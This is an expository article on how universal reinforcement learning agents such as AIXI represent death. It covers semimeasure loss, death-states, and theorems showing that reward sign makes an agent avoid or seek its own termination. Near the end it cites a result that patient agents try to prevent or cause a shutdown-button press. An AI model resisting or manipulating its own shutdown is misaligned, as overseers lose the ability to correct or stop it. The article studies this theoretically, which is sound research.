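# Death and suicide in universal reinforcement learning

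## What is a universal reinforcement learner?

Universal reinforcement learning is the mathematical theory of an ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, can learn any surroundings a computer could simulate, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its definition doesn't mention life or death, but such an agent, if it controls its own inputs, may come to treat staying alive as its whole task, and may seek its own death if its rewards are renumbered to run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a version of the second result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Both results depend on small choices in how the theory sets up the agent, its rewards and its probabilities.

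### Actions, percepts and value

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a repeating cycle. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment, which is everything other than the agent, returns a percept eₜ. The percept consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions move the motors in its wheels and limbs and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far, written a₁e₁a₂e₂….

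A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. For most purposes, the policy is the agent. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given a history and an action. Much of reinforcement learning makes simplifying assumptions about the environment, for instance that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to know, or that the agent can always return to where it was. The universal theory makes neither assumption, so an environment may hide most of its state and may contain traps that the agent can never leave.

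The agent's aim is reward over the long run, but an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, and then there is nothing to compare. So the theory gives each time step k a weight γₖ, chosen so that all the weights together add up to a finite number. The value of a policy in an environment, given the history so far, is

V = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …], where Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

E stands for the expected amount when the policy picks the actions and the environment supplies the percepts. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value in the same range as the rewards, which is 0 to 1 by convention.

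Suppose only two steps count, with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5, so that Γ₁ = 1.5. Policy A earns 0.8 at the first step and 0.2 at the second. Policy B earns 0.2 at the first step. At the second, it earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A has value (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.6, and B has value (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 1.5, about 0.43, so the agent follows A. If both steps counted equally, A would have value 0.5 and B 0.55, and the agent would follow B.

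Whoever sets up the problem must choose the discount, since no single rate is correct. The most common choice is geometric, γₖ = γᵏ for a fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight, so later steps have little effect on the agent's decision.

### Three agents: AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

An agent that knows the true environment, written μ, only has to plan. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses the name AIμ for the agent whose policy has the highest value in μ. Hutter acknowledges that this achieves little, because if the environment is known and deterministic and the agent's lifetime is finite, one could find the best policy by checking every possible behaviour. AIμ is useful mainly for comparison, as a perfect planner that has all the facts.

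AIξ does not know which environment it is in. It has a finite or countably infinite list of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a starting weight w(ν) greater than zero. ξ is the weighted mixture of all the candidates, and AIξ follows the policy with the highest value in ξ. After each percept, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the percept and dividing by the probability ξ assigned to it.

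Suppose the agent's mixture contains two candidate environments, both with a lever. In the first, which starts with weight 0.8, pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In the second, which starts with weight 0.2, it always gives 1. The agent pulls the lever and gets 1. The mixture had assigned this a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the weights become 0.4/0.6 and 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67 and 0.33. A second reward of 1 makes both weights 0.5, and a third changes them to about 0.33 and 0.67. A single reward of 0 would permanently reduce the second candidate's weight to 0.

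The value of a policy in ξ is the average of its values in the candidates, using the current weights. This gives the agent a reason to explore without any special instruction. Pulling an unfamiliar lever may reduce its reward now, but if what it learns would let it get more reward later, the lever's value already includes that expected gain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that the same calculation also ends exploration, because novelty in itself adds no value once the agent is certain enough.

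AIXI is AIξ with a particular list of environments and particular weights. The list contains every "lower semicomputable semimeasure" (the next part explains this term), a class that includes all computable environments and others. The weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν on some fixed universal computer. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

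Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the two halves of this recipe to old philosophical maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Ockham's razor favours the simplest. Catt's example is the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which could be the start of π, of the fraction 355/113, or of infinitely many other sequences. Both π and the fraction continue with a 2, but the eighth digit is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. Until it saw that digit, AIXI would keep both, weighted by the length of their shortest programs, along with all the more complicated explanations that fit.

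According to Genewein and colleagues, the resulting agent is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in any single environment. The average also depends on the choice of universal computer, because that choice determines which programs are short.

The agent may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes, although Leike shows that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth if the true environment is on the list. Nor will AIXI eventually act as well as the best agent in every environment that has one, as Catt claims it will. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that applies to every deterministic policy, including AIXI's. For each such policy, there is an environment in which it keeps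 falling short of the best possible value by close to a quarter of the whole range, however long it has been learning.

### Why the probabilities need not add up to 1

A semimeasure is like a probability measure, except that the probabilities it assigns to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. For example, a mixture might contain ten equally weighted programs that have all reproduced the data so far. If five of them print 0 next, three print 1, and two never print anything again because they halt or loop forever, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.2, which is assigned to no symbol, is called the semimeasure loss.

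There is no general way to find the two useless programs and start again with the other eight. If we run all ten, some will print quickly, but among the rest, a program that will print next year looks the same today as one that never will. This is the halting problem, and no algorithm can tell the two kinds apart in every case. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes this point about the whole class of programs that define semimeasures. An algorithm can list them all, but none can "filter out" those with missing probability.

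The watcher can, however, keep a tally for each symbol, adding a program's weight to the tally of the symbol it prints. The tallies never fall, and in the limit they reach 0.5 and 0.3. A function is lower semicomputable if a computer can approach it from below in this way, and AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable. Normalisation here means rescaling 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they add up to 1, and it would remove this property. Each new output would raise one rescaled figure and lower the other, so the watcher could no longer treat the current figures as lower bounds.

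Restricting the mixture to computable measures would exclude the troublesome programs, but the resulting mixture could not be both computable and universal. A mixture is universal for a class if, for each member of the class, it gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. This guarantee lets the mixture learn. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, posted in 2010, records that no computable measure is universal for the computable measures, and gives this as one reason for introducing semicomputable ones. For any computable measure, there is a program that consults it and prints the less probable bit at every step. Another computable measure can predict this output with certainty, but the original measure gives the first n bits a probability of about 2^(−n) or less, which eventually falls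 below any fixed fraction. Martin and colleagues add that, because of the halting problem, no lower semicomputable measure is universal for the computable measures either.

So the gap remains at every step. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves this for the version of the mixture that predicts a string of bits without any actions. After a string x, the missing probability is the weight of the programs that print x and nothing more. Such programs always exist, because for any program that prints x and then continues, a somewhat longer program can run it until it has printed as many bits as x contains, then stop. The missing share after n bits is therefore never below c × 2^(−K(n)), for some constant c greater than zero. This bound is tiny for most n but never zero.

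A gap can change an agent's choices because the value adds up rewards multiplied by their probabilities, so missing probability counts as zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter give an example they call the "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. Always choosing action 1 has value ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, the interaction is still running at step t with probability 2^(−t), so the value is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔. The agent therefore chooses action 1, even though action 2 gives twice the reward when the interaction continues.

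Martin and colleagues interpret the missing half in such a case as the agent's chance of dying. The example also shows why the numerical values of rewards can matter. If the environment is a measure, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them leaves the best policy unchanged. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states this result only for measures. When probability is missing, the constant is added only in histories that continue, so it can change which policy is best.

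### An ideal agent outside its world

Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity and a computer can approximate the mixture only from below, with no way to determine how close the approximation is. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program that keeps revising its guess at AIXI's next action is guaranteed to settle on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value without any finite calculation revealing the tie. Another is an older definition of value for agents with an infinite horizon, which conditions on surviving forever. With the definition used above, a limit-computable agent does exist if we accept a policy within some small margin ε of the best.

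Researchers still study AIXI because it gives an upper bound on how well an agent can perform, and because theorems about it do not depend on the details of any particular machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because its list of environments is arguably the most general there is. Genewein and colleagues are more reserved about its practical use. They write that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for modest gains, and that a way to turn the theory into algorithms that scale "remains elusive".

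For the subject of death, the idealisation that the agent is separate from its environment matters more than incomputability. Hutter's 2003 paper models the two as separate computers, each with working memory that the other cannot access ("mutually inaccessible work tapes"). One channel carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing the player.

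Leike notes that the separation between agent and environment is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but it is false for a robot. The robot's processor is part of its environment, so a flood in the room could damage the processor and change the policy it runs. AIXI cannot represent this properly even in principle, because its list holds only semicomputable environments and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them, so no environment on the list contains AIXI. Several groups have tried to model the agent as part of its environment. One approach gives both the agent and its candidate environments access to a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about machines which can themselves consult it, so that the agent can reason about itself. Wyeth and Hutter view this approach favorably, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

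In the standard model, nothing in the environment can damage the agent, slow it down or rewrite its policy. The environment can affect the agent only by sending it percepts or by sending none.

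## How can the theory represent an agent's death?

The environment can affect AIXI only through percepts, so the theory has to represent the agent's death through them. Either the percepts stop, or they keep arriving but never change again. Martin and colleagues define death in both ways and prove that a value-maximising agent behaves the same under either definition if the unchanging percept carries a reward of 0.

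### A percept that never arrives

Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action and μ the true environment. The semimeasure loss at this point is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ μ(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e. Martin and colleagues define the agent as dying at time t if it takes an action and the environment returns no percept, so L is its probability of dying at that step.

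If the environment fails to produce even one percept after an action, the interaction ends permanently. A policy specifies actions only for histories that end in a percept, so the agent has no next action, and without an action the environment produces no further percepts.

The definition covers any pattern of mortality. The agent might face a 1% risk of death at every step, a risk that grows with age, or a risk that depends on how close it has gone to a cliff. Martin and colleagues point out that infinitely many semimeasures fit any such sequence of death probabilities.

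Wyeth and Hutter show that we can account for all of a semimeasure's missing probability if we count finite histories as possible outcomes. They treat the probability lost after a given history as the probability, measured from the start, that the interaction ends exactly there. They prove that, under this reading, any semimeasure whose total is 1 at the start corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories. Their example is a source that gives every string of n bits (for n of at least 1) a probability of 2^(−n−1), half of what a fair coin would give it. This source has a one-half chance of never producing a bit and a one-half chance of producing fair coin flips forever.

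### A state with no way out

In the other definition, the percepts continue. The agent is in a death-state at time t if, at that step and every later one, the environment is certain to return the same death-percept eᵈ, whatever the agent does:

μ(eᵈ | history up to step k, aₖ) = 1 for every k ≥ t and every choice of actions.

Martin and colleagues define the death state through its percepts because the universal theory uses histories and has no separate notion of a state. The observation in the death-percept is irrelevant, since nothing the agent learns from it could help. The agent receives the death reward, rᵈ, at every step from death onward, so the value of being dead is exactly rᵈ, which the environment's designer has to choose.

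This definition does not distinguish death from other permanent conditions. For example, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs an environment with a "hell", where the agent receives a reward of 0 forever once it departs from a prescribed policy. This hell meets the definition of a death-state with rᵈ = 0.

An environment with a death-state might also have semimeasure loss, so the agent could die in two ways. Martin and colleagues deal with this by showing how to turn any semimeasure loss into a death-state.

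### Turning a gap into a death-state

Take any environment μ, with or without gaps, and build a matching environment μ′ as follows:

1. Add a death-percept eᵈ that is not among the percepts of μ, and give it a reward of 0.
2. As long as eᵈ has not appeared, keep the probability of every other percept as it was in μ.
3. Give eᵈ the missing probability, L(h, a).
4. Once eᵈ has appeared, give it probability 1 at every later step.

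The next-percept probabilities in μ′ add up to (1 − L) + L = 1, so μ′ is a proper measure. At each step, the chance of entering the death-state in μ′ equals the chance of a missing percept in μ. The policy also needs actions for histories that contain eᵈ, but these can be arbitrary because they have no effect.

Now compare the value of one policy in the two environments. Its value is a weighted sum of the rewards it expects at each future step k. In μ′, this expected reward has two parts. One comes from futures in which eᵈ has not appeared by step k. These contain the same percepts with the same probabilities as in μ, so they contribute the same amount. The other part comes from futures in which eᵈ has appeared, where the reward at step k must be rᵈ. If we leave rᵈ open for the moment, instead of setting it to 0, the result is

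The agent's value in μ′ equals its value in μ plus rᵈ × D, where rᵈ is the reward in the death state and D = (1/Γₜ) × Σₖ γₖ × (probability that the agent is dead by step k).

When rᵈ = 0, the last term vanishes and the policy has the same value in both environments, which is Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues. They state it only for a death reward of 0, but the formula also gives the converse if death is possible within the agent's horizon. D is positive for any policy that has some chance of dying while future steps still carry weight, so any nonzero death reward changes that policy's value.

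The death reward rᵈ can affect behaviour only if the agent has some influence over when it dies. If the risk of death at each step is the same whatever the agent does, D is the same for every policy, so changing rᵈ shifts every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

### A death reward that nobody chose

An agent that uses semimeasures will act as if every step after its death gave a reward of 0 (Theorem 5), even if its designer never thought about death. The 0 comes from the way the agent calculates value, because steps that never happen add nothing to the sum. An action that is certain to end the interaction therefore has a value of exactly 0. Whether that makes death attractive depends on whether the agent's other rewards are below or above 0.

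Martin and colleagues infer that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. This follows from the theorem. They also argue that because two such different definitions agree, we should be more confident that both capture something fundamental. That argument is weaker, because the definitions agree only if the death reward is set to 0. With a death reward of 0.3, agents using the two definitions could choose different actions. The theorem lets us translate one definition into the other, but it gives no independent reason for setting the death reward to 0.

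### The perilous environment with a death-state

In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, always choosing the safe action 1 has value 1. Action 2 gives twice the reward but ends the interaction half the time, and always choosing it has value ⅔.

To recompute the ⅔ with an explicit death-state, let the agent receive eᵈ, with a reward of 0, whenever the interaction would have ended. If it always chooses action 2, the first four steps are:

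| Step | Weight | Chance alive | Added by reward of 2 | Chance dead | Added by death reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 7/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/128 | 15/16 | 0 |

These steps add up to about 0.664, and the full series adds up to ⅔, as before.

A shortcut is to let v be the value of always choosing action 2 for an agent that is still alive. With these weights, the present step always carries half of the remaining weight, and all later steps together carry the other half. The agent survives the step with probability ½, in which case it gets 2 now and a future worth v. Otherwise it enters a death-state worth 0. So v = ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × v) + ½ × 0 = ½ + v/4, which gives v = ⅔.

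The two actions have the same expected reward at the next step, since a ½ chance of 2 has the same expected value as a certain 1. The agent prefers action 1 only because it would lose all later rewards if it died. Choosing action 2 once and action 1 ever after has value ¾, which is ¼ less than always choosing action 1, because the later steps would have contributed ½ and the agent loses them half the time.

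With a death reward of rᵈ, the value of always choosing action 2 is ⅔ + ⅔ × rᵈ, because D is also ⅔ here. At rᵈ = ½ this equals 1, and the agent is indifferent between the two actions. Above ½, it chooses action 2 every time. So the agent will choose the action that risks death even when the reward per step for being dead is only slightly more than half the reward for playing safe.

### Removing the gap by normalisation

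Normalisation removes the gap without adding a death-state. It divides the probability of each next percept by the total for all of them:

μ_norm(e | h, a) = μ(e | h, a) / (1 − L(h, a)).

In the perilous environment, the percept that follows action 2 has probability ½, and normalisation raises this to 1. Always choosing action 2 then appears to have value 2, twice that of the safe policy. An agent that plans with the normalised probabilities will therefore always choose action 2, although in the real environment this kills it after two attempts on average. If an action is certain to end the interaction, the normalisation formula gives 0/0, so the probabilities of what follows are undefined.

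Normalisation rescales probabilities one step at a time, so the result can differ from assuming that the agent survives forever. Suppose the first percept is A or B, with probability ½ each. After A, the interaction always continues. After B, it ends at the next step with probability ½ and otherwise continues forever. Normalisation leaves A and B at ½ each, because their probabilities already sum to 1. But among the histories that never end, A is twice as probable as B, so an agent that assumed its own survival would give A a probability of ⅔.

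### Do rewards earned before death count?

The value function used so far is the recursive one. Its name comes from the fact that we can calculate the value of a history from the values one step later:

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) × Σₑ μ(e | h, a) × (γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁V(h, a, e)).

Here a is the action the policy picks after h. Each reward counts in proportion to the probability that the agent lives to receive it. Later events do not affect a reward the agent has already received.

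AIXI originally had a different value function for infinite horizons, the iterative one. To calculate it, pick a distant step m and consider only the histories that last until m. Add up all the discounted rewards along each of these histories, multiply each total by the history's probability, and sum the results. Then let m grow without limit:

V_iter(h) = (1/Γₜ) × lim (m→∞) Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) × μ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

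If μ is a measure, the interaction never ends and the two functions agree. They differ when μ's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, because the iterative function leaves out every history that ends, including the rewards the agent received before the end.

In an example from Leike and Hutter, action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. With ε = 0.01 and the weights from the perilous environment, the recursive value of α is ½ and that of β is 0.005, so a recursive agent takes α. The iterative value of β is also 0.005, but that of α is 0, because its only history ends. An iterative agent therefore takes β and gives up 99% of the available reward. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the iterative agent may obtain an arbitrarily small fraction of the available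 reward.

Leike and Hutter describe the iterative value as one that "conditions on surviving forever". This is slightly loose, because a conditional expectation would divide by the probability of survival and the iterative value doesn't. A policy that risks death therefore loses iterative value, whereas conditioning on survival would leave the risk out. In the perilous environment, an agent that always chooses action 2 has no chance of living forever, so the policy's iterative value is 0. Its recursive value is ⅔, or 2 with normalised probabilities.

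The iterative definition came from adapting minimax search, a method for two-player games, to environments that involve chance. Leike and Hutter changed it mainly for computability. If rewards are non-negative, the recursive total cannot fall as the calculation looks further ahead, so a program can approach it from below. The iterative total can fall, because a history that has contributed so far may turn out to end. Leike and Hutter decline to discuss whether it is reasonable to think an environment might end. In *Bad Universal Priors*, they mention the agent's death as another possible interpretation of the missing probability, but add that "nothing hinges on the interpretation".

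If we interpret the gap as death, only the recursive function fits. Wyeth and Hutter intend it to mean that the interaction ends and the agent receives the discounted rewards it has collected so far. Theorem 5 also depends on the recursive function. If we add a death-state with reward 0 to Leike and Hutter's example, the environment becomes a measure, and both functions give α a value of ½. Without the death-state, the recursive value is still ½ but the iterative value is 0, so the two definitions of death are not equivalent for an iterative agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says that such an agent "only values trajectories for which it lives forever", so a long and well-rewarded life that eventually ends would be worth no more to it than immediate death.

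### Death as overwritten code

In both definitions, the agent's policy remains after its death. After a missing percept, the policy is still a complete rule, but it never receives another input. In a death-state, it keeps choosing actions, but they have no effect. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) describe a kind of death that changes the policy itself. They place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it, and an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is there. Their "survival agent" has a utility of 1 at each step if its current code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise.

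This kind of death can be temporary. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, choosing action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and restore it at the next, while percepts continue throughout. Neither of Martin and colleagues' definitions can represent such a recovery, because an agent cannot leave a death-state and a missing percept ends the interaction. A temporary gap in the percepts could not represent it either. Time in the model advances only when a percept arrives, so a pause of any length before the next percept would be indistinguishable from no pause.

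A missing percept also doesn't tell us why it is missing. The world may have ended, or only the agent may have stopped. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* uses semimeasures for policies as well as environments, so in that setting the missing item could equally be an action that the agent failed to take. A death-state at least represents death explicitly in the model, but someone has to choose its reward, and for a value-maximising agent it is no different from being locked forever in an empty room with the same reward.

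Overwriting the agent's code gives death a physical cause, but Ring and Orseau's test for survival is very strict because it compares the text of the code. Replacing the program with a differently worded one that makes all the same choices would count as death. Their agent is also only partly mortal, because the device that runs its code lies outside the environment, where nothing can damage it.

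## Why does the sign of the rewards decide whether the agent avoids or seeks death?

Death is worth 0 to an agent that plans with semimeasures, whatever the rewards for staying alive are. If those rewards are all above 0, death is the worst outcome for the agent, and if they are all below 0, it is the best. Martin and colleagues prove both results for AIμ, which knows the true environment and therefore which of its actions would kill it.

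### The two theorems

Both proofs start from Lemma 6, which states that an action a′ that is sure to end the interaction has a value of 0. After such an action, every possible next percept has probability 0. The value of a′ is a sum in which each term is multiplied by one of these probabilities, so it is 0 whatever the rewards are.

The theorems also assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0. Otherwise, every action has a value of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

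Theorem 7 covers bounded rewards that are never negative:

1. By Lemma 6, a′ has a value of 0.
2. Some other action has a value different from 0. Non-negative rewards cannot add up to a negative number, so this value is above 0.
3. AIμ takes an action with the highest value, so it does not take a′.

Theorem 8 covers bounded rewards that are all negative:

1. By Lemma 6, a′ again has a value of 0.
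2. Any action that is not certain to kill the agent has some chance of producing another percept, which brings a negative reward. Later rewards cannot make up for it, since they are negative too. The value of such an action is therefore below 0.
3. The actions with the highest value are the ones that bring certain death, and AIμ takes one of them.

Martin and colleagues introduce Theorem 8 as a result about non-positive rewards, such as those from −1 to 0, but the proof works only if every reward is strictly below 0. If an agent could enter a room where the reward is 0 forever, entering would have a value of 0, the same as dying, so an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 might do either.

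The theorems named "Self-preserving AIμ" and "Suicidal AIμ" also cover only death that is certain and immediate, which is narrower than their names suggest. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues. AIμ takes the first action and is dead one step later. This is consistent with Theorem 7 because the fatal action still delivers a percept, so it doesn't count as immediate death, and at the next step every action is worth 0, so the theorem's assumption fails. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the agent will take a 1% risk of death.

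Neither theorem applies if some rewards are positive and others negative. By Lemma 6, AIμ still chooses certain death when every alternative has a value below 0, and avoids it when at least one has a value above 0.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change how policies rank if the probabilities of the next percept always add up to 1, because every policy then collects exactly c more at every step and its value rises by c. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this for the standard setting, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The proof relies on a constant c having an expected value of c at the next step whatever the agent does, which is true only if there is certain to be a next step.

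When probability is missing, the agent collects the extra c only at the steps it lives to see. Let D again be the discounted share of the future for which the agent expects to be dead. Then

new value = old value + c × (1 − D).

A positive c is in effect a wage for staying alive, and a negative c is a charge for it. Policies with different chances of survival have different values of D, so the shift raises or lowers them by different amounts and can change which one is best. Like the choice of a death reward, the shift matters only if the agent can influence when it dies. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless in any case, because it stretches every value in proportion and leaves the 0 of death where it was. (All this takes missing probability to mean death, and there is another reading under which adding a constant changes nothing.)

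Wyeth and Hutter do not shift the rewards in their perilous environment, but we can calculate the effect. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 and kills the agent half the time. An agent that always chooses action 2 has D = ⅔, so adding c to both rewards changes that policy's value from ⅔ to (2 + c)/3. The value of always choosing action 1 changes from 1 to 1 + c.

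| c | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −½ | ½ | 1½ | ½ | ½ |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

The two values are equal at c = −½, and when c is lower, the agent always chooses the deadly action. Both rewards are still positive at the tie, so positive rewards are enough to make the agent avoid certain death, but not the risk of death. In the bottom row, the chance of dying itself makes action 2 more attractive. Even if action 2 gave a reward of −2, the same as action 1, its value would be −0.67, compared with −2 for action 1.

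In the top row, action 2 still earns one extra point per step, but this barely affects the decision. The agent would lose so much by dying that it would refuse a risk of death far smaller than one half.

### How much risk is a task worth?

The value function determines how much extra reward offsets a small risk of death, though Martin and colleagues do not calculate it. Suppose the agent can receive a reward of b > 0 per step with no risk of death. A risky policy gives b + g per step, but at every step it kills the agent with probability p before the reward arrives. The discount is geometric with factor γ, so the current step carries a share 1 − γ of the total weight.

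Playing safe forever is worth b. Now let the agent take the risk for one step and then return to safety. With probability 1 − p it survives, and gains g on a step of weight 1 − γ. With probability p it dies, and loses a future worth b. The risk therefore pays if (1 − p)(1 − γ)g is greater than pb, which we can rearrange as

g/b > p / ((1 − p)(1 − γ)).

An agent that survives faces the same choice again, so if the risk is worth taking once, it is worth taking every time. Comparing the two permanent policies therefore gives the same condition. We can check this condition in the perilous environment, where p and γ are both ½ and the threshold is 2. Action 2 has a g/b of 1, which is below the threshold, so the agent refuses it. Subtracting ½ from both rewards lowers b to ½ and leaves g at 1, so g/b equals the threshold and the two actions tie, as the table shows.

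For a more realistic risk, let p be 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.1, so the agent takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of death at each step if the reward for working is at least 10% higher than the reward for staying safe. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 1, so the reward for working must be double the safe reward, and with γ = 0.9999 it must be eleven times as large. When p is small, the threshold is close to p multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. An agent with a longer horizon is more cautious because it has more future reward to lose.

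A high baseline has the same effect. Suppose idling safely gives a reward of 0.5 and the risky task gives 1.5, with p = 0.001 and γ = 0.999. Then g/b is 2, and the agent chooses the task. If we add 9.5 to both rewards, they become 10 and 11. The task still gives one point more than idling, but g/b falls to 0.1, and the agent always idles. If rewards are limited to the usual range of 0 to 1, an agent that can safely get 0.5 can at most double its reward, so at γ = 0.999 it would refuse any task with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death per step.

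If b, the reward for safe idleness, is 0, the agent has no safe reward to lose by dying, so any positive g justifies any risk short of certain death. A designer who wants an agent to do dangerous work should therefore keep b as close to 0 as possible. If b is negative, the agent will give up some reward for a chance to die. With b = −1, p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, it would accept up to about 0.1 less reward per step in exchange for a 0.1% chance of death.

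An unavoidable risk of death makes the agent more willing to take further risks, because it has less future reward to lose. Gao (2021) remarks in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that a discount factor of 0.9 could stand for a 10% chance of never reaching the next state. Similarly, if every step carries an unavoidable risk q, the agent's threshold for accepting a further risk is what it would be with γ(1 − q) in place of γ. For γ = 0.999, an unavoidable risk of 1% per step lowers the threshold for an extra one-in-a-thousand risk from about 1 to about 0.09.

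The horizon has a similar effect outside the universal theory. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that, under conditions that seem innocuous, artificial agents with a shutdown button will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must give something up to do so. The more patient the agent (the closer its γ is to 1), the more it will give up.

### The same effect in ordinary reinforcement learning

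Martin and colleagues call the dependence on the reward range surprising, and trace it to the agent's use of semimeasures. But ordinary reinforcement learning has the same dependence wherever a task can end. A well-known example comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. An agent moves about a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. It starts at the bottom left. The top right square ends the run with a reward of +1, and the square just below it ends the run with a reward of −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Every other square pays the same reward R per step, with no discounting. The chapter gives the best policy for four ranges of R:

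| Reward per step, R | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads straight for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and risks slipping into −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Makes for +1 but takes no risk of slipping into −1 |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits forever |

Other ranges between these have their own policies. Only the reward for remaining in the grid changes from range to range, and the exits keep the same values. In the third range, Gao writes, the agent is very cautious to avoid the −1 exit. In the corner square next to it, the agent pushes against the outer wall, away from the exit, until it happens to slip sideways out of the corner. In the other square beside that exit, it pushes against the blocked square for the same reason.

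In the last range the agent also avoids the +1 exit, although reaching it was presumably the intended goal. Without discounting, any R above 0 is enough for this, because staying forever earns infinite total reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and ignoring slips, the agent would avoid the +1 exit only if R were above about 0.01.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why adding a constant c to every reward can change the best policy when episodes end. Reward shaping means giving a learning agent extra rewards as hints. In the potential-based kind, each state has a number called its potential. The agent gains a state's potential, discounted by γ, when it enters the state and loses the potential when it leaves, so the hints cancel out and the best policy stays the same. But the agent never leaves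 a final state, so that state's potential has to be 0 for the hints to cancel. Adding c to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), so it violates this condition.

Under this condition, adding c to every reward is harmless if the agent is also given c for each step after the episode ends. Because the potential is 0 in the final state, the move that ends the episode must carry an extra reward of c/(1 − γ), which is the discounted sum of c at that step and every later one.

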